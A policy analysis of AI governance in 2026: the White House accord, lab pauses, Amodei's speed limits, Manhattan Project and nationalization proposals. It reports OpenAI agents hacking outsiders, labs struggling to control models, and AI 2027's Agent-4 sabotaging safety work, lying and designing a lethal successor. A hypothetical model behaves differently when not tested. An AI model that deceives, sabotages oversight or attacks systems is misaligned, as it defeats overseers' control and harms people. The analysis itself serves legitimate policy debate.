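The companies and the White House read the accord differently. Basu summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Sacks announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, as if the matter were settled, while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". In November Amodei wrote more warmly that the accord encouraged steps across the industry similar to his embedded evaluators. The comparison is only partly fair, because an external auditor checks whether a company's controls work, perhaps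 once or twice a year, while an embedded evaluator would be present if the company decided to ignore those controls.

Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubted the wisdom of relying so heavily on self-policing when models were getting better at hacking. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, said that only liability, regulation and a change in the "race dynamics" would reduce the risk. The accord helps a careful lab slightly, because its competitors have promised to pay for the same auditing. But it doesn't include a slower pace of research, which is the delay that labs most wanted to share.

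### Labs that held back alone

OpenAI tested Sacks's promise of tolerance almost immediately by halting the rollout of a new model on September 28 over safety concerns. The next day, Altman told CNBC, "We are pacing our progress, which includes sometimes not training a model". He also said OpenAI would delay going public until it could "make confident safety decisions".

The White House did not visibly punish OpenAI. Brockman signed the accord with Trump the day after the halt, and in the following two months there were no reports of canceled contracts or threats over the halt. By contrast, Trump banned Anthropic's products from the government three days after Hegseth's ultimatum in February. OpenAI's legal trouble that autumn, such as California's lawsuit, was over too little caution.

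This is good evidence that an American lab can hold back a finished model, but weaker evidence that it can slow its research. OpenAI had not refused the government anything, and in June officials had asked the company to limit a release. A lab that halts a rollout can also still use the model internally. There was also reason to doubt how cautious OpenAI had become. That same day, while Altman was speaking at a product launch, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outsiders.

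OpenAI's response to the July attack came closer to slowing research. Altman said the incident forced the company to pause its model training. OpenAI wrote in its public account, which Nolan quotes, that it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the more capable of the models involved, an internal prototype, so that its own researchers could not use it. No official is known to have objected, but the pause lasted only two weeks, and few politicians would have wanted to defend a model that had just attacked an American company.

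By late November, pressure to hold back was also coming from inside the labs. On November 24, Axios reported that many OpenAI and Anthropic employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). The companies had struggled to contain or control some of these models in tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, and pointed out that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

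Six days later Anthropic announced two limits on its own research. It would delay its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Parekh. And for 14 days after training any model that advanced the frontier, it would not use that model for research on making future models more capable. These limits come closer than anything else in 2026 to the kind of slowdown a government worried about China might want to prevent.

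Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, to $98.85, so investors did not seem alarmed. As of December 5 the administration had not publicly retaliated, but five days is too soon to conclude much. Six weeks is 15% to 23% of an American lead of six to nine months, and the country would lose much less than that because other American labs kept working.

### Amodei's proposed speed limits

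Anthropic presented the two-week wait as a first step toward a law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation based on five principles. Three would make labs assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. The other two would limit how quickly AI can take over building its successors, and pace progress at the frontier more broadly. Parekh, citing Reuters, reports that the law would limit speed by requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days.

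A lab can keep working during the wait, but only with its older models. Suppose a new model would make research 30% faster than the old one. In a 14-day wait, the lab does work that would have taken about 11 days with the new model, so it loses about three days. In a wait of 60 to 90 days, it would lose two to three weeks. If the new model made research ten times faster, the lab would lose nearly the whole wait. Like human review of each round of research, the limit therefore delays a lab only a little today, but much more once AI does most of the research.

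Olle Häggström, a mathematician who writes about AI risk, thinks the voluntary wait is almost worthless. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he assumes, optimistically by his own account, that six more generations of Claude will come between the takeoff of recursive self-improvement and the level of capability he fears. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days at most. Under the proposed law, six waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to between 12 and 18 months, about the extra time that Amodei said in September could greatly reduce the risk.

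But 12 to 18 months is also longer than the whole American lead, and the law would apply to every American frontier lab. If Chinese labs kept working at full speed, they could move ahead before the six generations were over. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei answers that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to slow China down. He wants Congress to pass three bills, including one on chip security. He made the same argument for slowing China in January, and the speed limit depends heavily on it. Without tighter controls or an agreement with China, an official could accept everything Amodei says about the danger and still conclude that the law would give China the lead.

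Amodei opposes stopping altogether. He calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, though he says Anthropic would stop if it believed nobody could build AI safely. His disagreement with the White House is therefore narrower than it can seem. Both want the United States to stay ahead, but they differ over how much of its lead it should give up for safety and whether the law should require this of every lab.

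### Do the labs want rules to protect themselves?

Many critics think the labs are asking for regulation because it would help them. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, accuses Anthropic of regulatory capture, which means shaping rules to protect itself from competition. It compares Anthropic to a drug company that designs an approval process too expensive for generic drug makers. Anthropic would benefit most from restrictions on open models, which anyone can download and run without paying Anthropic.

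The timing gives critics some support. When Anthropic published its June essay, it was worth almost $1 trillion and preparing to sell shares to the public. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out in September that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow. A slowdown that applied equally to every lab would preserve that lead.

In a June post quoted by Willison (2026), Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher who favors open development, proposed a test of whether a company really wants to slow recursive self-improvement. He argued that the lab with the best model should give everyone else access to it but not use it for its own frontier research. In his view, the frontier would then stop advancing and the leader would gain no extra power. He complained that Anthropic was doing the opposite. In November, Anthropic adopted the restriction on its own use, but only for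 two weeks per model.

Howard's rule would require the leader to give up more than an equal speed limit would, so it is a better test of sincerity, but it would do less to slow AI. Once a second lab had used the leader's model to build a better one, that lab would become the leader and have to stop. A third could then overtake it, and the frontier would keep advancing as long as labs kept overtaking one another.

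Robert O'Callahan, who signed the July statement, writes in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026) that everyone he knows who signed it is sincere. He suspects that some critics look for hidden motives because the alternative is frightening. He is probably right about his colleagues, but sincere people can still support a policy that enriches their employer.

The details of Amodei's proposal are better evidence. He wants federal law to be mainly a minimum, so that states could pass stricter rules, and he opposes letting companies use compliance to protect themselves from lawsuits. A company that wanted regulation mainly for protection would probably ask for a single lenient federal standard and immunity from lawsuits. Anthropic's own version of the speed limit also applies only to models that advance the frontier, so a similar law would put little burden on small companies far behind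 it.

The charge of capture is therefore stronger against some of Anthropic's proposals, such as giving the government power to block models that fail safety tests, than against the speed limit. The charge doesn't settle whether a slowdown is a good idea, because a rule can both help Anthropic and make AI safer. It does support Karpf's doubt about letting the industry police itself. Amodei now wants Congress to write the rules, while the White House has left most of the policing to the companies.

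## Proposals for a Manhattan Project for AI

The accord of September 2026 left AI development to private companies. Some people in Washington want the government to lead it instead, and they often compare the idea to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The comparison implies one national goal, public money, secrecy and speed. The actual proposals range from large contracts with the existing labs to a single organization that controls most of the country's AI chips.

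### The original project

In 1942, fearing that Germany would build an atomic bomb first, the United States put its army in charge of building one. The project cost about $2 billion and at its peak employed more than 100,000 people, most of whom did not know what they were making. Contractors did much of the work. The chemical company DuPont built the reactors that made plutonium, and the University of California ran Oppenheimer's laboratory at Los Alamos. *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), an analysis for Epoch AI, puts the project's peak spending at 0.4% of the country's annual output, equivalent to about $122 billion a year today. The project also had a top priority rating, which put its orders ahead of other customers'.

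In November 1944, American investigators found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany, the rival that had justified the project, was nowhere near a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos the next month, but almost everyone else stayed. Oppenheimer testified in 1954 that the laboratory never worked harder to go faster than in the months after Germany surrendered. The war with Japan had given the project another purpose, so momentum was not the only reason it continued.

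The pseudonymous writer Gwern, in a comment reprinted in Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, argues that the Manhattan Project's leaders should have asked at that point what they would do once they had the bomb and every other power wanted one. A state AI project would face a similar question if China turned out not to be racing, or agreed to slow down.

### The Commission's recommendation

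The best-known proposal came in November 2024 from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress set up in 2000 to advise it on China. The first item in its *Comprehensive List of the Commission’s 2024 Recommendations* (2024) was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence. The Commission wanted Congress to give the executive branch money and broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies. It also wanted the secretary of defense to give a "DX rating" to items the AI industry needs.

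DX is the higher of two priority ratings under the Defense Production Act, and the Pentagon reserves it for a few programs, such as nuclear missile submarines. Suppose a chipmaker can ship 100,000 chips this quarter. A cautious lab that refused to join the national project has ordered 40,000, and the project then orders 80,000 with a DX rating. The chipmaker has to fill the project's order first, which leaves 20,000 chips for everyone else. The rating could therefore hold back the lab even if nobody told it to do anything.

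Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea, told Axios (2025) that the project would have to work through contracts with AI companies, as the original Manhattan Project had. Asked whether humans might lose control of general AI, he said there were risks to confront along the way, but that he would rather the American government had it than the Chinese government. He was comparing American control with Chinese control, and did not address the case where neither government controls the AI.

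The Commission's evidence is in *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), a chapter of its annual report. The chapter describes the Chinese government's efforts to catch up, including more than $150 billion of state-led investment in chips since 2014 and a plan to expand national computing power by half between 2023 and 2025. But it also reports that the United States leads in advanced chips, total computing power and AI models, and cites an estimate that Chinese companies were about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced logic chips.

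Another commissioner, Jacob Helberg, went further, telling Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI", in a story carried by ThePrint. Obsolete objected that the 793-page report mentions general AI only where it recommends that the United States build it. That is correct, though the chapter does support the weaker claim that China wants to lead in AI. Kyle Chan of Brookings contradicted Helberg, telling a House committee that Chinese policymakers were not aiming for general AI (Chan 2026).

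Kuiken argued instead that Washington should assume China could surprise it at any time and should not wait for spies to report a breakthrough. DeepSeek's success in early 2025 made this more persuasive. Truman's advisers had reasoned similarly about the hydrogen bomb. But no evidence could count against the argument, since on its logic a lack of signs of a Chinese project would only mean that the surprise was still to come.

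Congress has not created the program. Its budget law of July 2025 gave the Energy Department $150 million for AI in science, some of it for early work on "self-improving" models, but that is about a thousandth of what the Manhattan Project's share of the economy would be today. The defense act passed that December required the Pentagon to form a committee to study general AI. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's priorities have also changed. Its *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) opens with a proposal for a single agency to handle export controls and sanctions.

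### The Genesis Mission

On November 24, 2025, Trump signed *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), an order that describes the country as in a race for AI dominance. Hendrix (2025), in *Trump Executive Order Launches AI ‘Genesis Mission’*, reported that the White House called the mission "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project".

The order puts the Energy Department in charge of building the American Science and Security Platform, which will connect the supercomputers of the department's 17 national laboratories, including Los Alamos, to the government's scientific data. The platform will train models for science and create agents to "test new hypotheses, automate research workflows, and accelerate scientific breakthroughs", according to the order as quoted in COSSA's *Trump Administration launches AI-focused ‘Genesis Mission’*. An AI system might propose a new alloy,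 have a robotic laboratory make and test it, and use the result to choose the next one, a process that a University of Washington summary calls "closed-loop" experimentation.

An executive order cannot appropriate money, so the mission depends on what Congress gives the department. In December 2025 the department announced more than $320 million in awards and signed cooperation agreements with 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. In February 2026 it published a list of 26 scientific problems to work on. The order required a first demonstration of the platform on at least one problem by August 21, 2026.

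The Genesis Mission mainly applies AI to science and does little to speed up the frontier labs. *Trump Administration Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Boost Science through AI* (McKenzie, 2025) reports that its stated aim is to double the productivity of American research. Its fields include fusion, biotechnology and materials, as well as better chips, which would eventually help the labs. The largest machine the Department of Energy has announced, at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, is to have 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, equivalent to very roughly 230,000 H100s. SpaceX's Colossus 2 already has the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s. The executive order does not require any lab to develop models at a particular pace, so a frontier lab could take part in the mission and still slow its own research.

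### How large a training run the state could make

Berg and Ho asked what would happen if the government actually attempted a Manhattan Project for AI. They assumed that it would pool the country's private AI computing power and spend as large a share of the economy as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo moon program did at their peaks. They concluded that by the end of 2027 such a project could train a model with 2 × 10²⁹ arithmetic operations, about 10,000 times as many as OpenAI used for GPT-4 and about two years ahead of the existing trend. This is roughly ten times what Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had forecast for a data center in about 2028.

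They reached this figure in two ways. The first assumes spending at Apollo's 0.8% of output, or $244 billion a year, for three years. A fifth of the money goes to things other than hardware. At the H100's price, each dollar spent on chips buys 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations per second, and they assume this improves by 30% a year. The chips then run for 100 days at 40% of their peak speed, using less precise arithmetic that doubles the number of operations. Together, these inputs give 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations.

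The second method extends the trend in Nvidia's sales to American companies and gives about 27 million H100-equivalents. Berg and Ho say these could perform about 3 × 10²⁹ operations in 100 days, although the same assumptions about speed give closer to 2 × 10²⁹.

They estimated that the project would need 7.4 gigawatts of electricity, more than New York City uses on average, and thought new gas plants could supply it. This estimate is probably too low, because they appear to have reduced the power in proportion to the chips' 40% utilization. A chip doing 40% of its maximum arithmetic still draws most of its maximum power. The true figure could be about twice theirs, which would make electricity a more serious obstacle than they suggest.

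Private companies have since exceeded the spending that Berg and Ho assumed, without a state project. Early in 2026 Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft planned about $650 billion of capital spending for the year, most of it on data centers, and the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) describes a continuing surge. But no single site comes close to the scale Berg and Ho described. On their assumptions, Colossus 2, the largest site, would perform about 8 × 10²⁷ operations in 100 days. That is around 20 times the computation used to train Grok 3, the largest model when they wrote, but only about 4% of their estimate.

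The difference is mostly in who controls the chips. Companies spread them over many sites and use a large share of them to serve customers. Berg and Ho calculated that combining the chips, with no extra money, would allow the largest training run to happen about a year earlier. The government would therefore add little by spending more. To get the speedup, it would have to take computing power from companies already using it.

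Their estimate also assumes that the project can use all those chips well. They warn that a war over Taiwan could interrupt the chip supply, and that large training runs need smaller trial runs first, which take time no matter how many chips are available. People would also have to interpret the results, unless the project left that to AI agents.

### Whether rivals would sabotage it

The main objection to such a project comes from Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI and now leads AI at Meta. All three also want the United States to stay strong in AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) ask how Beijing would react to an American project that openly aimed at superintelligence. If the Americans succeeded and kept control of it, they could dictate terms to China, and if they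 lost control, China would suffer along with everyone else. Either way, Beijing would have a strong reason to stop the project before it finished.

China could start by spying on the project. It could then bribe or blackmail an employee to corrupt the training data, or have hackers degrade a training run. If that failed, it could attack the cooling or the power supply and, as a last resort, bomb the data center. Hendrycks and colleagues say that building the data center underground would take three to five times as long and still leave the project open to hackers and disloyal staff. They call the resulting standoff "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and think it could delay superintelligence without a treaty.

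One reply is that countries can deter only what they can see. Satellites could easily spot a site with millions of chips, but not a new method that made training ten times cheaper. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold calls this an observability problem. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI inspectors might one day read a rival's code on site and report only whether it broke the rules, though they admit this is speculative. Their threat therefore works better against a giant state project than against a lab whose agents quietly find better algorithms.

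China also seems unlikely to carry out the most drastic threats, since bombing an American data center could start a war between nuclear powers. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that bombing would probably be unnecessary, because training runs are so unpredictable that hackers could spoil one without leaving much sign of an attack. But if the Americans don't recognize the sabotage, they will try again. They might also mistake an ordinary failure for an attack and retaliate.

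Supporters of a state project can more persuasively reply that the danger exists without one. Hendrycks and colleagues say that corporations are already funding several "AI Manhattan Projects". If Beijing fears American superintelligence, it has reason to sabotage OpenAI as well, and the government could guard a single project more closely than companies guard their offices. This reply weakens the objection considerably, but a declared national bid for dominance would still alarm Beijing more than the same research at competing companies, especially if Washington had pooled all the companies' chips.

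If sabotage works, Washington could hold back a dangerous Chinese project instead of overruling a cautious American lab. But this would depend on finding the Chinese project early enough, and on Beijing not sabotaging American projects in return.

### A cautious lab inside the project

A lab's ability to slow down would depend on the form of the project. Under contracts like those Kuiken described, a lab could decline to take part and continue at its own pace, though it might wait longer for chips. If the government pooled the chips, as Berg and Ho assume, the lab could still refuse to train its next model, but the project would train one on the lab's former chips. This would override the lab's decision to slow down, even if the lab kept its name, owners and safety policy.

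A lab that joined would lose some of the checks that outsiders now provide. Evaluators such as METR would need security clearances, and employees who thought the work was becoming dangerous could not sign a public letter about it. In July 1945, the physicist Leo Szilard and dozens of colleagues petitioned Truman not to use the bomb on Japan unless Japan had first been offered surrender terms and refused them. They sent the petition through official channels, and Truman probably never saw it. Clearances would also exclude many researchers. Hendrycks and colleagues say a large fraction of the top researchers such a project would need are Chinese nationals.

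On the other hand, a single project would remove the competition between American labs, which is the main reason they give for not slowing down alone. The labs would not need an antitrust waiver to slow down together, and stronger security would make it harder for China to steal a model while the project paused for tests. The director could spend six months of the American lead on safety without a domestic competitor getting ahead. A state project could be the strongest form of support for a careful lab. The Commission's version is less promising, because Congress would have given the director the job of "racing".

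Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in a race would accept a 10% or greater chance of losing control of AI. They contrast this with Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project, who reportedly would not have gone ahead if the chance of the bomb igniting the atmosphere was above three in a million. They place this episode after Germany's defeat, when the pressure was lower. But in his 1956 memoir, Compton dated his conversation with Oppenheimer about the danger to the summer of 1942, when both men feared that Germany was ahead. He wrote that it would be better to accept Nazi rule than to risk ending humanity.

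The correct date makes the example more encouraging, because it shows that a leader of a secret wartime project could put a limit on risk ahead of beating the enemy. But Compton's limit never delayed the project much, because physicists could calculate whether the atmosphere would burn, and their early results were reassuring enough for the work to continue. Nobody can yet make a similar calculation for an AI system that designs its successor, so a director with Compton's standards might have to stop for months or years and justify the delay to the president.

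## Scenarios in which the government takes over the labs

A government that wanted to run AI development today would have to start with the frontier labs, which have the best models and employ most of the people who understand them. Nationalization means taking ownership or effective control of these companies. When the US Army started the Manhattan Project in 1942, by contrast, no company was making atomic bombs.

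### Forms of takeover

The word "nationalization" can obscure as much as it clarifies, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*. One reason is that a government can own a company without controlling it, or the reverse. In August 2025 the US government took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel, but got no board seat and promised to vote with the board on most matters. Two months earlier, it had taken a single "golden share" in U.S. Steel as a condition of letting a Japanese company buy the steelmaker. The share pays nothing but lets the president veto plant closures. When U.S. Steel planned to stop processing steel at an Illinois plant that September, the commerce secretary reportedly warned that Trump would use the share, and the company backed down. A golden share in an AI lab could let a president veto a pause in training.

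A second form of takeover is a merged national project, which combines the labs' chips, models and researchers under one director, though the companies might still exist as legal entities. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) notes that a president might use the Defense Production Act to buy up or allocate so much computing power that nobody outside the project could train a frontier model. This would have nearly the same effect as nationalizing the labs.

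In the third form, which the research group Convergence Analysis calls "soft nationalization", the government gradually adds different kinds of control through contracts, security rules and officials inside the company. *Soft Nationalization* (2024), the group's forecast, lists thirteen sets of measures, such as vetting a lab's employees, classifying its research, rationing its computing power and joining its management. Each one can look like ordinary regulation, so it may be hard to identify when a lab lost the power to slow down.

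Convergence Analysis expects full nationalization only as a last resort, because the companies behind the labs are worth trillions of dollars and would fight it in court and in Congress. A reader objected that these obstacles would matter much less once officials became very worried about superintelligence. The group replied that the government mainly wants control over uses that affect national security, and can get it without owning the labs.

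### Aschenbrenner's forecast

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted a government AI project in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected officials to start asking in 2026 or 2027 whether the country needed a Manhattan Project for AI, and he expected some form of project to exist by 2027 or 2028. A frightening demonstration, such as an AI hacking critical systems by itself, could change minds as quickly as COVID had in March 2020, when Congress approved trillions of dollars within weeks.

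He pictured a joint venture between the government, the labs and the cloud companies, similar to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing. The military would not necessarily employ the researchers. The labs would merge more or less voluntarily, and a few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site.

Decisions about safety would then pass to a government chain of command. In an example Aschenbrenner gives, tests of the latest model are ambiguous and a three-month delay might settle them, but spies report that China has stolen the model and is racing ahead. He does not say what the project should do. He admits he is "not confident" that a government would handle such a choice well, and argues only that competing startups would handle it worse.

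### The vote in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed scenario about a fictional American lab, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. It draws on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play the governments and companies involved. Rodriguez and Cox report that its millions of readers included Vice President Vance.

In the scenario, the government takes control gradually. In February 2027 the president decides against nationalizing OpenBrain because his advisers warn that it would end the progress that makes the company valuable. Chinese spies then steal one of the company's models, and the White House adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team. In May the Pentagon's contract starts to require security clearances. OpenBrain sidelines or fires some employees who sympathize with AI safety because it fears they might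 leak. The clearance requirement, which was meant to stop spies, therefore removes some of the people most likely to object later.

By September, OpenBrain relies on a model called Agent-4 for most of its research. OpenBrain's safety team finds signs that Agent-4 is secretly sabotaging work that could expose its real goals, and someone leaks the team's memo. The government responds by expanding its contract with OpenBrain to create an Oversight Committee of company leaders and officials, which has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

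The worried researchers tell the committee that years of progress are happening in weeks, that the whole project depends on Agent-4, and that trusting it risks an AI takeover. Their opponents answer that the evidence is inconclusive and DeepCent is only two months behind. To keep the lead during a slowdown, the government would have to sabotage the Chinese project, probably with military strikes, or secure a last-minute treaty. The chief executive proposes more safety training and monitoring so work can continue at almost full speed.

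The authors wrote two endings:

- **Race.** The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. Some quick fixes make the warning signs disappear but do not solve the problem, and Agent-4 designs a successor that serves its own goals. China offers large concessions in exchange for a pause, but the president refuses because the United States is winning. The successor eventually kills everyone with a bioweapon.
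- **Slowdown.** The committee votes 6–4 to slow down. Researchers isolate copies of Agent-4, question them separately and catch them in contradictory lies, which is enough evidence to shut it down. The safer replacement speeds up research 20-fold instead of 70-fold, and OpenBrain loses its lead. It regains the lead because the president has shut down the projects of five other American companies and sold most of their computing power to OpenBrain, raising its share of the world total from 20% to 50%.

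If two committee members changed their minds, one ending would become the other. In the slowdown ending, the committee gets proof of the danger only after it votes to slow down, so it would have chosen the race if it had insisted on proof first.

In the slowdown ending, the committee now has up to ten technology executives and up to ten officials, including the president, and it controls a superintelligent AI that no voter or court can check. Kokotajlo and colleagues think slowing down was the right choice, but they do not recommend this path. In 2026 they published *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which, according to Rodriguez and Cox, the United States and China agree to a verified deal that delays superintelligence until 2040. Larsen described the aim in Axios' *First look* (2026) as spreading development over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

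### The forecasts compared with events

*Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (May 2026), a scorecard, found that most of his forecasts about technology had come true or were on track, while most of his political ones had not. The labs had not merged, Congress had not spent trillions, and Washington had loosened its export controls. In July OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, an attack close to the frightening demonstration he had in mind. The White House responded two months later with a nonbinding accord on auditing. The Genesis Mission uses the Manhattan Project's language but leaves the frontier labs alone. Aschenbrenner could still be right, because his deadline runs through 2028.

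*AI 2027* put the best Chinese lab about six months behind in mid-2026, close to the six to nine months that several people estimated that year. It also had Beijing starting to merge its AI companies by then, but DeepSeek, Alibaba and the others were still competing in December, at least publicly. Its authors have since stressed that 2027 was their most likely year for human-level AI, and that their median estimates were somewhat later. The most important part of the scenario, the vote, is set in October 2027, so nobody can check it yet.

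The scenario also gave OpenBrain a lead of three to nine months over its American competitors. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control* (2026), a follow-up by different writers, notes that several labs were close together at the start of 2026, and gives OpenBrain two competitors only a month behind. This matters for the vote because if a committee slowed down only OpenBrain, another American lab would soon take the lead, so the committee would need power over all three.

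The politics of 2026 also differed from those in *AI 2027*, where the trailing American companies ask for rules to slow the leader and the president sides with the leader. In 2026, the head of one of the leading labs asked for rules to slow every company, including his own, and the president refused.

Convergence Analysis made the prediction that has held up best. It wrote that the government "will not choose to slow the pace of frontier AI development" without an agreement that includes China, though it might restrain particular risky uses that bring little advantage. Trump's refusal in September fits the first part of the prediction. The pause on cryptography fits the second part less well, since a new way to break codes would give the NSA a large advantage.

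### Government stakes and outsiders in the labs

On June 5, 2026, Trump said the government might take stakes in leading AI companies, and named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. According to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI would donate shares to a proposed "Public Wealth Fund", Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to go further, and Anthropic was staying out. Sam Altman then suggested that each leading AI company give the government a 5% stake, according to a Financial Times report summarized in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026). In October Trump still described the stakes as only a possibility, telling TIME, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*).

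Hale (2026) reported in *'It would make 'em rich'* that Trump's stated purpose was to make Americans rich, not to control safety. Five percent of a company worth $1 trillion is $50 billion, but that stake is too small to outvote the other shareholders. It might affect a cautious lab mainly by changing the government's incentives. If a slowdown lowered the share price, the treasury would lose money, so officials would have a new reason to oppose it. A disaster would lower the price much more, but a government that sells its shares within a few years may care more about next year's growth.

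Government stakes in the labs would also meet resistance in Congress. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that Rand Paul, a libertarian Republican, and Chuck Schumer, the leading Senate Democrat, have criticized Trump's interventions in private companies.

The government has put few people inside the labs. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the NSA, joined OpenAI's board in 2024, but he does not represent the government there. Anthropic has promised to embed evaluators, but they will be outside experts. The SAFE AI Act would send in government evaluators, but it is still a draft. No current arrangement gives an official a vote on whether a lab starts its next training run, like the vote the Oversight Committee has in *AI 2027*.

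### Arguments for a takeover

Aschenbrenner thinks security alone would justify a government project. He argues that private companies cannot keep out Chinese intelligence, and that a lab's precautions are useless once a less careful government has stolen its model. Adequate protection would require strict vetting, constant monitoring and guarded buildings, which he doubts any startup could provide.

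His second argument is about accountability. If superintelligence will be the most powerful weapon in the world, he would rather have an elected government control it than a chief executive. Courts, laws and officers who refuse illegal orders have long restrained the American military, while the labs' special governance structures "collapsed the first time they were tested". He was probably referring to November 2023, when OpenAI's nonprofit board fired Altman and had to take him back within days.

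People on the left make a similar argument. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that the country cannot leave to oligarchs. According to a summary by the Ukrainian site InternetUA, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders wrote in The Guardian in August that the United States should consider nationalizing OpenAI and Anthropic if they prove commercially unviable, so that the labs could serve the public. A government that took over a bankrupt lab to serve the public might be in less of a hurry than one that took over a successful lab to beat China.

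The third argument, that a single project would end the race between American labs, matters most to a lab that wants to slow down. But a law that held every lab to the same limits would have much the same effect without a takeover.

### Arguments against it

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, concludes with great uncertainty that a single project would probably do more harm than good, mainly because of the risk of concentrated power. Competing labs have the skill and the motive to expose each other's misconduct, and they sell their best models to the public to keep up. A single project could keep its best systems for itself and the president. Someone inside could also train them to be secretly loyal to one person or faction, and fewer outsiders would be able to detect it. The government could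 later drop any checks and balances it had promised, because no competitor would punish it.

Forethought doubts that a merger would calm the race with China. Pooled computing power would probably give the United States a longer lead, and so more time to pause at a critical moment. However, China might merge its own labs in response, or blockade Taiwan. If the government had merged the labs to beat China, officials might also find it politically harder to pause, even with a longer lead.

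The security argument for a single project is weaker than it looks. A single project would have fewer systems to protect and more help from the intelligence agencies, but it would also be a more valuable target, and China might attack it earlier and harder. The government could also provide some of the same protection to separate labs.

Adam Thierer objects in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026) that people have called for political control of every major new technology, always in the name of safety, security or jobs. That history is a reason to be suspicious of calls to control AI, but it does not rule out that AI is more dangerous than earlier technologies.

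Another problem is that the Pentagon would probably be the project's main customer. In its January 2026 memo, the Pentagon told the armed forces to worry more about moving too slowly than about imperfect alignment. If the same officials set the schedule and judged whether a model was safe, they would have to overrule their own schedule to approve a delay. The United States had a similar problem with the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Congress abolished the Commission in 1974 and gave safety regulation to a separate agency.

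Military control does not always lead to carelessness, though. The US Navy has run hundreds of reactors on submarines and ships since the 1950s and reports that it has never had a reactor accident. Its nuclear program answers to both the Navy and the Energy Department, and its director serves for eight years, so he doesn't depend on the next promotion. The Soviet navy, which was racing to catch up with the Americans, had several fatal reactor accidents.

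### A request for three months

Suppose the government has just merged the labs into one project under the Pentagon. The safety team finds that the newest model behaves worse when it has no reason to suspect a test. The team asks for three months to find out why before the project trains a successor. Intelligence agencies estimate that the best Chinese lab is four months behind.

If the project stops completely for three months and the Chinese lab does not, the American lead falls from four months to one. If the project delays only the training run and continues its other research at half speed, the lead falls to two and a half months. But the four-month lead is only a best guess. If the real lead is equally likely to be two, three, four, five or six months, a complete stop has a one-in-five chance of leaving the United States behind and the same chance of leaving the two countries level.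 The three-month length of the stop is also a guess, and a team that finds a serious problem will ask for more time.

In the earlier illustration, an American lab had a 10% chance of losing control at full speed and 5% when working carefully, against 20% for a Chinese lab. If working carefully raises the Chinese lab's chance of getting there first from zero to 20%, the total risk of losing control falls from 10% to 8%. Two officials could accept all these numbers and still disagree about whether to slow down, because one fears a Chinese win more and the other fears losing control more.

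Formally, the president would decide, because the Pentagon answers to him. In practice, the director might decide, or at least choose what the president hears. The safety team might not have the clearance to learn whether the four-month estimate came from a spy or a satellite photograph, and the intelligence analysts could not judge the safety tests. Only a few people would see both sets of evidence, and the four-month estimate is easier to put in a briefing than an ambiguous test result.

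Something similar happened before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986. Engineers at the company that made its booster rockets advised against launching in cold weather. NASA managers challenged the advice, and the company's managers withdrew it. The presidential commission on the accident found that the officials who made the final decision did not know the engineers had objected.

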